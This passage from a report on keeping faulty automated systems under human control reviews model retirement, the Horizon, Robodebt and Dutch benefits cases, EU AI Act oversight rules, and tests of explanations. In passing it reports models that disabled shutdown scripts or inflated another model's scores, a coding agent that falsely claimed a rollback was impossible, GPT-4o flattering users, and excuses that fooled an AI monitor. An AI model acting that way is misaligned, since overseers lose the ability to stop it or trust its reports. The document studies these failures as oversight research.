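The policy does not let a model delay its own withdrawal. Anthropic says it does not commit to acting on the preferences it records from models. It retires models because it needs the capacity for new releases, according to *Model deprecations*. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, but not for more time. Anthropic then developed a standard process and published a support page.

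Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request, because of its unusual character and its popularity with users and researchers. Opus 3 does not appear to have talked its way out of retirement, since it had said it was "at peace" with the decision. It did request a way to share its thoughts, and after Anthropic suggested a blog, it began publishing weekly essays there.

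Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview, and how much a model trusts the company, can bias the model's answers. Training may also influence them. Kahn notes that the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude include an assurance that the company will try to preserve Claude's weights, so a calm answer may partly reflect that assurance. Anthropic has said it will act on models' preferences at least when doing so costs little. Keeping a model available does not easily meet that test, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves. Anthropic has not promised to do for other models what it did for Opus 3.

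## Opaque systems that stayed in use after they were known to fail

A system can stay in use despite years of evidence against it, even if it produces no text to justify itself. The UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits gave the people they affected a figure or a decision without usable reasons. All three remained in use for years after someone had documented a serious problem.

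Only the Dutch model was AI in the current sense, because it learned from past applications which new ones to treat as risky. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and Robodebt automated a calculation that a clerk could have done by hand.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | 1999 | 2015 | 2013 |
| First documented warning | 1998, inside Fujitsu | Late 2014, in government legal advice | 2017, from the national ombudsman |
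| Withdrawal | First version in 2010; a later version still in use in July 2025 | November 2019 | 2020 |
| Years from warning to withdrawal | About 12 for the first version; 27 and counting for Horizon as a whole | About 5 | About 3 |
| People harmed | About 1,000 convicted; about 10,000 eligible for redress | About 433,000 sent unlawful debts | Tens of thousands of parents in the wider scandal |
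| What kept it going | The Post Office's insistence that the data was right | Expected savings, and a burden of proof on recipients | Pressure to catch fraud, and secrecy about the scores |

The delays are measured slightly differently. The Dutch ombudsman criticised how the tax authority treated parents but did not criticise the model, so three years is at best a rough estimate of the delay.

### Horizon's false shortfalls

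Postmasters run Post Office branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for money missing from their accounts. They kept those accounts on paper (technical appendix to a High Court judgment, Judiciary of England and Wales, 2019) until Fujitsu's Horizon software replaced the paper records. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in Horizon sometimes made accounts show gains or losses that had never happened, and that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the first branches received the software. Information Age's *Fujitsu helped convict PO managers over buggy software* reports testimony that the company knew of "significant deficiencies in the product, code and design" as early as 1998.

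Postmasters began to complain about the fault almost as soon as they had the Horizon software, and members of Parliament later took up their cause. The Post Office kept insisting that the data was accurate, and from 2000 to 2013 it used that data to prosecute people in England and Wales. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland did the same for some years longer. Courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people. The families of 13 people who died by suicide blame Horizon. The inquiry considers this link a real possibility but cannot confirm it.

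In 2019, some 20 years after the first complaints, a High Court judge accepted the main arguments of about 555 claimants who had sued the Post Office over its Horizon accounting software. Parliament quashed hundreds of related convictions by statute in May 2024.

The Post Office had by then replaced the software twice, in 2010 and 2017. The 2010 version still produced false gains and losses. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, at first assumed that the 2017 version was more robust. He now writes that evidence from Fujitsu and from postmasters may not fully support this.

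Williams also concludes that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version could make such errors. He has left the evidence for later volumes, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has yet to publish, so it is too early to say exactly who knew what.

The accusations led to repayments and guilty pleas, which anyone at the Post Office who wanted reassurance could treat as further evidence that Horizon worked. Suspended postmasters who got their branches back had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. People charged with both theft and false accounting had a strong reason to admit false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison.

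Software that is right almost all the time can still cause many innocent people to be accused. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and that a bug creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. That makes 52 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 26, two thirds of all shortfalls are false, even though the bug leaves 99.99% of balances unaffected. The software's general reliability is therefore weak evidence that a particular postmaster stole anything.

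### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The change took effect just as the Post Office was installing Horizon.

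In principle, a defendant need only show that the software may not have been working correctly to overturn the presumption, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about Horizon's bugs, while a postmaster had little more than an unexplained shortfall. In a February 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. She said defendants could not take on the corporation, "let alone look in the black box".

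The presumption can't explain all the harm. Scottish courts, which apply their own law of evidence, also convicted postmasters. Roughly 1,000 people were convicted, so at least about nine in ten of the 10,000 people eligible for redress were not. Many of them lost money or their livelihoods because the Post Office enforced its contracts, which it could do without a criminal prosecution.

The old rule might not have saved the people who were convicted. The Post Office told courts, expressly or by implication, that Horizon's data was wholly reliable, and it might have offered the same assurance under the old rule. But someone would have had to vouch for the computer in each case, which would have been harder to do honestly once Fujitsu had a list of known bugs. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both the old rule and the presumption outdated. It adds that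 people affected by any reform need the resources to use it. For a defendant, those would presumably include an expert who can examine the software.

Peers tried twice in 2026 to change the law. The first amendment would have restored the old rule. The second would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Chakrabarti withdrew both. In Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the postmasters, says the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through court rules instead. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

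The government has practical reasons to be cautious about restoring the old rule. The Ministry of Justice notes that prosecutors use computer evidence in large numbers of driving cases, and that the rule, if restored word for word, could now cover text messages and social media posts. The ministry would prefer a rule that covers software that generates evidence, such as Horizon or an automated fraud detector, but not devices that merely record it. Arbuthnot replied to the worry about cost by pointing out that France, Germany and India all demand more proof that computer evidence is reliable, and their criminal courts still function. He took these examples from a letter the minister had sent him.

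Records kept for checking a system can be faulty too. Information Age reports that Fujitsu developer Gerald Barnes testified about a problem his team identified in 2008 that caused Horizon's audit logs to report duplicate transactions inaccurately. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the courts' IT that lost evidence, overwrote it or made it appear lost, and says that officials covered up the bug. Anyone who checks a coding agent's report against its log therefore needs to know that the log works.

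### Robodebt and averaged income

Robodebt put the burden of proof on welfare recipients. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half while correctly reporting no income. Their annual income was $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. Under the scheme, they would be treated as having concealed $13,000 while on benefits. People in this position had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, and if they could not, Centrelink treated the average as correct.

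Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law on benefits. The government went ahead with it the next year and counted the expected savings in its budget. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that debts calculated this way had no proper legal basis. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no ruling to cite. Ministers did not abandon debts based on averaging alone until November 2019, when the government was about to concede a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

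### The Dutch risk scores

The Dutch model scored applications for childcare benefits, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Staff did not see why an application had scored high, so they began with a suspicion they could not question, and parents did not know the model existed. For several years the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority later found to be discriminatory.

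The model helped to decide whom officials investigated, but much of the harm in the wider scandal came from the law and the people applying it. The tax authority would demand a whole year's benefits back over a small paperwork mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice until October 2019. Nobody can say how many of the families would have avoided these demands if the model's scores had been fair.

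A decision made without stated reasons is hard to contest, because the person affected can dispute the result but not the step that produced it. Johnson and colleagues describe such a case in Arkansas, where an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of state-provided home care. Nobody in the state could explain to one of them why the hours had fallen. That person asked officials to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors, but this took three years and a court ruling.

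### If the systems had explained themselves

A fluent false explanation might have helped expose Horizon's faults or hide them, depending on what it said and who read it. If Horizon had printed "you entered the same £400 withdrawal twice on Tuesday" under a shortfall, a postmaster could have checked the receipts, and finding the claim false would have been strong evidence of a bug. A vaguer explanation about mistakes in handling cash could have made the fault harder to find. Some postmasters already suspected their staff or relatives when money seemed to be missing, and such an explanation would have seemed to confirm their suspicions.

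The greater danger of a fluent explanation from Horizon would have been in court. Postmasters knew whether they had taken the money, but jurors did not, and they would have judged the explanation much as Kim and colleagues' participants judged answers to trivia questions. However, the Post Office already told postmasters, courts and Parliament that the data was sound, so a generated explanation with the same message might have made little difference.

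A false explanation would probably have done Robodebt more harm than good. People remember when they were out of work, and anyone unemployed in March could have immediately rejected the statement "you earned $1,000 in the first fortnight of March". A faithful explanation, such as "We divided your annual income by 26", would have been even more useful because it would have shown every recipient the same mistake, including those who assumed they must have filled in a form wrongly. But even this might not have ended the scheme much sooner. Newspapers were explaining the averaging error by early 2017, and the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

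A fluent explanation would have been most likely to hide the Dutch fault. Discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and almost any single file contains something that could justify a closer look. An explanation might have accurately mentioned a missing signature but left out nationality, just as the prose in Pratama and Tseng's loan case left out the size of the loan. A right to an explanation, such as EU law now provides, would have helped these parents only if the explanation was faithful. Even then, officials might have chosen not to read it, like the participants in Chan's experiment who avoided learning that a profitable rating might be discriminatory.

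### Why organisations gave algorithms up

Most of the 24 abandoned algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' study were dropped by choice of an owner, usually after criticism became public. Oregon had been piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published an investigation. Two weeks later, the state decided to drop the tool. Complaints settled in private were less likely to lead to change, which fits the experience of postmasters who paid their shortfalls individually.

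Independent tests also helped. Many organisations cited the same audit when they stopped selling or using facial recognition. It had found that commercial systems were less accurate for women and for some races. In Missouri, officials announced their plans for a home-care algorithm in advance, and legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. Critics of systems already in use often had no comparable access. For example, if only social workers are allowed to operate a tool, outsiders cannot test it with made-up cases.

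People gave up consumer products faster than systems that organisations used on others. Users of a product know that it exists and can often see its mistakes. Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, gave harmful advice, and a user described it on Instagram. A vice-president of the association accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected. The association later withdrew Tessa. The chatbot's fluency did not keep it in use, because anyone could read its advice and show it to others.

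When owners would not cooperate, critics had to rely on legislators or courts. New laws banning a type of algorithm outright worked much faster than lawsuits under existing law, which took years. After an algorithm cut people's care in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement. Johnson and colleagues also cite a Dutch ruling against an algorithm for detecting benefits fraud, but the ruling concerned SyRI, a separate system, so it isn't evidence of how the childcare model ended.

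Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did not reopen its past decisions, though British exam boards responded to worldwide protests by replacing all the grades an algorithm had assigned, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family wrongly accused of fraud. The technology often survived too. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program for predicting where crimes will happen, the company that sold it changed its name to Geolitica. Another company bought some of Geolitica's technology in 2023 and still maintains versions of it.

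These patterns come from 40 well-documented campaigns, and Johnson and colleagues could study only the reasons that appeared in public sources. An owner that said it withdrew a product because of bias may also have been losing money on it.

### Who pays for the errors

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* uses the term "algorithmic inertia" for an organisation's failure to update a model it relies on to track a changing world. It identifies four causes: assumptions that nobody revisits, superficial changes, too much trust in simulated futures, and a separation between the people who build a model and those who use it.

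Its first example is Zillow, an American property company that bought houses at prices based on its own algorithm, planning to renovate and resell them. When the market became more volatile in 2021, the algorithm did not keep up. Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on every house it sold in the last quarter of that year, wrote off $881 million and closed its house-buying business.

The credit-rating agency Moody's kept using its mortgage model for longer. Lenders were approving riskier loans with less paperwork, but Moody's adjusted the model to win more business, without making it more accurate. By 2008, Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating. Committee members sometimes overrode the model's results when they disagreed with them, although few people at Moody's understood how the model worked.

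Horizon and Robodebt only partly fit the idea of inertia, because their faults were there from the start, whereas Zillow's and Moody's models failed to adapt when conditions changed. The cases also differ in who lost money from the errors, which may matter more than whether a system explains itself. Zillow lost money on its algorithm's mistakes and stopped using it within months. Investors bore much of the cost of Moody's mistakes, and the company did not settle with the US authorities until 2017. When Horizon reported a false loss, the Post Office collected the money from the postmaster, and when Robodebt calculated a false debt, the government collected it from the recipient. An owner that profits from its system's errors has a reason to keep the system even if it never explains itself.

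### Comparing these systems with chatbots

These cases show that an opaque system can stay in use for decades, so a system's long life is not in itself a sign that fluent text protected it. They can't show whether opaque systems usually last for a longer or shorter time than chatbots, because Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch model are famous for how long their owners ignored complaints.

Such a selection can be misleading. In an invented example, organisations fix 90 out of 100 faulty systems within a month and leave the other ten running for ten years, so the average delay is about 13 months. Someone who studied only the systems that led to public inquiries would probably find an average of ten years.

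Averaging only the delays that have ended would also create an opposite bias, because it would leave out some of the longest. Of the 40 algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' study, 16 were still in use at the time of writing, so their full delays are not yet known.

The institutions also differ. The Post Office could prosecute the people who complained. Welfare recipients had no other provider, while an unhappy ChatGPT user can switch to a competitor. OpenAI can change a model without anyone's permission, and it rolled back the update that made GPT-4o flatter users about four days after fully releasing it. Reverting an accounting system is harder when every post office branch depends on the current one.

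Even the length of service depends on whether one counts a single version or the whole product. Horizon's first version lasted about 11 years, compared with 21 months for GPT-4o in ChatGPT. But Horizon as a product was still in use after 26 years, and OpenAI has never retired ChatGPT, only replaced the models inside it. A fault that carries over from one model to the next could last as long as the product.

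## Oversight that does not rest on the system's own account

Neither the Dutch officials who reviewed benefit applications nor the parents who applied got an explanation of the risk scores. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has rules for both groups. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee an AI system, and Article 86 concerns the people affected by its outputs.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The design must help them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

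In the European Commission's text, *Article 86* of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used an AI system, covering the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The bank's loan-scoring program would be covered.

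Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but that July the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators' main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

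EU lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 of the AI Act, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether anyone can use it, because they did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before those rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a strict reading, this exempts nearly every high-risk system now in use. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank could keep its old program outside the rules as long as it did not significantly change the design. A major repair could bring the program under the Act, so the bank has a small reason to avoid one.

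Even when Article 14 applies, its rule on automation bias may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that providers may treat the rule as a duty to display a notice. They add that the duty falls on providers, who control the interface, while the organisation using the system controls other causes of overreliance, such as workload and training. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI usually requires knowing what the right decision was. They argue that the law should require measures that make automation bias less likely, and that technical standards should refer to current research on it.

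### Explanations as grounds for an appeal

The two articles could work against each other, since explanations often make readers more willing to accept an output. But the people who read these explanations are in different positions. The loan officer sees the bank's paragraph before deciding and may know nothing else about the applicant. The nurse sees it after a refusal and knows her own career, so she would immediately see that "zero years in work" is wrong.

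*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, defends the right to an explanation by arguing that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons for them. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), similarly describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or taking legal action. An overseer who misses a fault can still learn of it from a successful appeal.

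A bank could serve both aims by sending the explanation to the applicant and withholding it from the officer until the officer has decided. Article 86 doesn't require the AI to write the explanation, so the bank could also send a list of the facts the program had used. That list would have exposed the missing employment record, which a fluent paragraph like the one in Pratama and Tseng's case might not have mentioned. Article 86 requires explanations to be clear and meaningful but does not explicitly require them to be faithful.

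Human oversight can also weaken an older right to information under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. As Ankolekar (2026) notes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, this right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". It may not apply when a doctor makes the final decision, even if the doctor simply deferred to the AI and can only pass on its conclusion. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI's output. But it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and much medical AI is classed as high-risk under product safety law instead. The AI Act may therefore give patients less of a right to explanations than Ankolekar suggests.

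### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to protect the loan officer's judgment is to ask for it before showing the system's answer. Article 14 will require a more limited check for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two people may already have seen the match, so the rule doesn't guarantee that they judge independently of the system.

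Evidence is mixed on whether people make better decisions when they answer before seeing the AI's advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, cite research in which interfaces that made users think harder, for example by adding delays, were effective. They also suspect that experiments exaggerate overreliance when they show the advice together with the question, because participants then have little reason to engage. But Xu and colleagues found that people's final accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions was about the same whether they answered before or after seeing the advice.

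Independent answers are useful for another reason, which is that they can reveal a failing system even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose that each decision is yes or no, that the program is right with probability *p* and the officer with probability *r*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree with probability

$$p(1-r) + r(1-p).$$

Officers who are right 80% of the time would disagree with the program 26% of the time when it is 90% accurate, 32% when it is 80% accurate and 38% when it is 70% accurate. The bank would see disagreement rise without waiting for loans to default. It would learn less from officers who had already seen the program's output, since seeing GPT-4's recommendations made MIT Solve's reviewers agree with them much more often.

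Blind judgments take more effort, since the officer has to do the work that the program was meant to save. Officers may also resent the extra step if they know the program is usually right. The bank could limit both problems by collecting blind judgments on a random sample of cases. About 500 would be enough to tell a rise from 26% to 32% apart from chance variation. In related advice, the law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides and feeding patterns of disagreement back into monitoring. The calculation fails if the program was trained on the officers' own past decisions, because the two would then make many of the same mistakes.

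### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Other remedies leave the advice in place and change how people read it. Bo and colleagues compared three of them in an experiment with 400 people, who each answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment doesn't test that remedy. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, and the other three saw one of these versions:

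- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, since the model might not know the full context.
- **Highlighting:** words that the model had been unsure about appeared in pink or red. Red marked those to which it had given a probability below about 37%.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice gave the argument or the steps of the calculation but left out the answer, so participants had to work it out.

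On the law school questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it.

Bo and colleagues looked at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and divided the share of right advice people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. On the law school questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio. The other two versions led people to reject more wrong advice, but people also seemed to reject more right advice. No version improved the ratio on the jars. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures mostly reduce reliance in general.

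Their ratio can improve when people simply become more sceptical. Suppose readers follow 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, a ratio of 2. If they become more reluctant without getting better at telling right advice from wrong (*d′* stays at 0.78), they might follow 40% and 15%, and the ratio would rise to about 2.7. The disclaimer's result looks better than this, since people also followed more of the right advice. But it is one positive result from three measures on two tasks, and the chance of at least one such result would be roughly one in four even if none of the measures had any effect.

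There are other reasons to doubt that a standing disclaimer would work for long. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues themselves expect people to stop noticing a message that appears every time. A loan officer might see it forty times a day, compared with four times in total for their participants.

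Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them find errors in three kinds of task. The bank might warn the officer that its program misreads missing employment records. This would probably help the officer much more than a general reminder, but the bank could give the warning only after discovering the fault, and by then it might as well fix the program.

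The versions in Bo and colleagues' experiment also had different downsides, though a disclaimer has almost none. Highlighting worsened people's opinion of the advice, and people took significantly longer to use the implicit answer. Highlighting has another weakness, because a model's uncertainty about which word to use can be high when its uncertainty about the fact is low, or the reverse.

### Explanations of uncertainty

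A system could also explain why it might be wrong. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) had people rate these explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, but didn't ask them to judge the claims. Ratings alone can't show whether the explanations help people catch errors. In the exam study, for instance, people rated one-sided explanations highly even though they accepted most of the wrong answers that came with them.

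In *Show me the evidence*, the same researchers (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) ran a more useful test. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's true-or-false verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Everyone could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty. The *d′* and *c* values in the table follow from the reported rates.

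| Shown with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

People who read about the uncertainty used the fewest wrong verdicts, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The gap of about 7 points between the two kinds of explanation has a margin of error of at least 8 points. The groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, so the explanations, if they had any effect, changed how willing people were to use a verdict.

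Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. In one example, the AI judged with 31% certainty that it was false that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Its explanation said that a headline denying the claim made it more certain, but that words in the same headline made it less certain because they matched the claim's wording. This may accurately describe what affected the model's certainty, but it's hard to see how a reader should use it.

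The documents may have mattered more. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both for every claim, and only three never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence was behind links to other sites, most people never opened a link. Warren and colleagues conclude that having the evidence at hand let people judge the AI's output well whatever explanation they saw. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

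Explanations did make people less thorough. Of those without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one. This did little visible harm here, perhaps because the explanations summarised the same documents. It could do more harm at the bank, where the officer has to open the file to learn about the nurse's eleven years of service.

### A test with planted errors

Since the effect of an explanation depends so much on the task and the reader, an organisation would do best to test its own system on its own staff. It can do this by planting errors, which also deals with Laux and Ruschemeier's problem of proof, because the tester knows the right answers. At the bank, the test could work like this:

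1. Collect past applications for which experienced staff agree on the right decision.
2. Damage some of them in realistic ways, for example by deleting an employment record. Run them all through the program so that it produces its own scores and paragraphs.
3. Sort the resulting errors by whether the paragraph contains a visible sign of the fault, such as "zero years in work".
4. Assign officers at random to see the outputs with or without the paragraph. Give a third group paragraphs from other applications, to find out whether any text at all has the same effect.
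5. Record how many right and wrong outputs each group accepts, and how long the decisions take.
6. Repeat the test with new officers and many more errors, to find out what would happen if the program got worse.

The table shows invented results for 1,000 decisions in each row.

| Program's accuracy | Shown to officers | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Judged correctly | Rejected in total |
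|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Score only | 720 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 77.0% | 230 |
| 90% | Score and paragraph | 828 of 900 | 65 of 100 | 86.3% | 107 |
| 60% | Score only | 420 of 600 | 140 of 400 | 68.0% | 440 |
| 60% | Score and paragraph | 540 of 600 | 252 of 400 | 68.8% | 208 |

When the program is 60% accurate, officers who see the paragraph let through 252 errors, compared with 140 for officers who see only the score. But the bank would still keep the paragraph in both rounds if it looked only at the share of outputs judged correctly.

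The repeat matters because officers may adjust to a worse program, which the break-even calculation for the skin study could not include. In this example, officers who see only the score become warier, and their acceptance of wrong outputs falls from 50% to 35%. Those who see the paragraph hardly change (65% to 63%). Total rejections rise by 210 without the paragraph but only by 101 with it, so a bank that relied on a rise in rejections to detect trouble would see a rise about half as large if its officers saw the paragraph.

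The main drawback is the staff time required. With 100 wrong outputs per group, the 15-point gap in the first round has a margin of error of about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the bank would need nearly 400 wrong outputs per group, which means almost 4,000 decisions per group if the program is 90% accurate. The bank could plant more errors to save time, but officers who notice that the program is often wrong may become more careful than usual.

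Testing AI monitors is much faster, since a monitor can make thousands of judgments in a day. The results would apply only to the monitor tested, because the excuses that persuaded Howe and Carroll's small monitor rarely persuaded a larger one.

Researchers have used most of these steps separately. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data behind energy forecasts, and Cai and colleagues gave AI judges explanations that belonged to other questions. None of the experiments described here combines all the steps or tests an organisation's own staff on the system they use at work.

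### Withdrawal rules set in advance

The Post Office and the Australian government both kept faulty systems in use for years after the faults were found. An organisation can make a system easier to withdraw by agreeing before launch on what would trigger withdrawal and how it would work. The evidence for these rules is much weaker than the evidence for the measures for readers, because it comes from cases in which something went wrong, and no controlled experiment described here has tested them.

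The most important safeguard is probably a limit on errors. Suppose the bank expects 5% of the program's decisions to be wrong, has experts check a random 400 each month, and agrees to suspend the program if they find 32 or more errors (8%). If the true rate stays at 5%, the bank would reach this limit by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the rate doubles to 10%, the bank would have about a 92% chance of suspending the program in the first month. Fixing the limit in advance also prevents the bank from deciding, after seeing the result, that 10% is acceptable.

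An overall limit can miss a fault that affects a small group, such as people who have just moved from abroad, so the bank would need separate limits for such groups. It would also need data on outcomes. For refused applicants, that means having experts re-examine a sample of refusals.

The checks should use records that the AI system can't write or edit. A scoring program is unlikely to tamper with its records, but an agent with broad computer access might be able to. Some models in shutdown tests disabled scripts or inflated another model's scores. Keeping logs on a separate machine would prevent much of this, but Horizon's faulty audit logs show that the records also need testing.

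Operators also need to practise rollbacks. Jason Lemkin recovered his database only because he tried a rollback that Replit's agent had said was impossible. A company that had practised the same recovery would have known that it worked and how long it took. The bank could switch the program off for one morning each year and have officers decide by hand. This would take some time and annoy a few customers, but it would show which of the six programs that read its output stop working without it.

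Someone must also have the authority to stop the system, ideally someone whose pay doesn't depend on keeping it running. In Chan's experiment, people who profited from an AI's predictions were more likely to avoid explanations that might reveal discrimination. Whoever has this authority can also suspend a useful system over a false alarm, which is another reason to agree on the limit beforehand.

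AI companies have recently adopted some arrangements of this kind. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that a central system can stop a model's output within a minute of a halt order. The halt doesn't depend on the model's own account of whether anything is wrong. But the time needed to carry out an order is only part of the delay in stopping a faulty system. It was a very small part at the Post Office, where the people in charge spent years denying that there was a fault.

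Outside evaluators could help. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were giving evaluators from other organisations access to work inside the companies. The evaluators can publish their own findings, although the companies can redact some material. They rely less on what a model or its developer says about the model, but the company apparently still decides whether to withdraw it. It is too early to know whether the evaluators' reports will lead to faster withdrawals.

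When a retirement is planned, users who depend on the system need notice and help moving to another one. A dangerous fault may require stopping the system immediately and helping them afterwards. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, which it reversed for subscribers within days, shows the risk of retiring a system without warning. The bank would need to have a replacement ready for the six programs before it switches off the old system, and to set the date early enough that nobody can use those programs to justify another year's delay.
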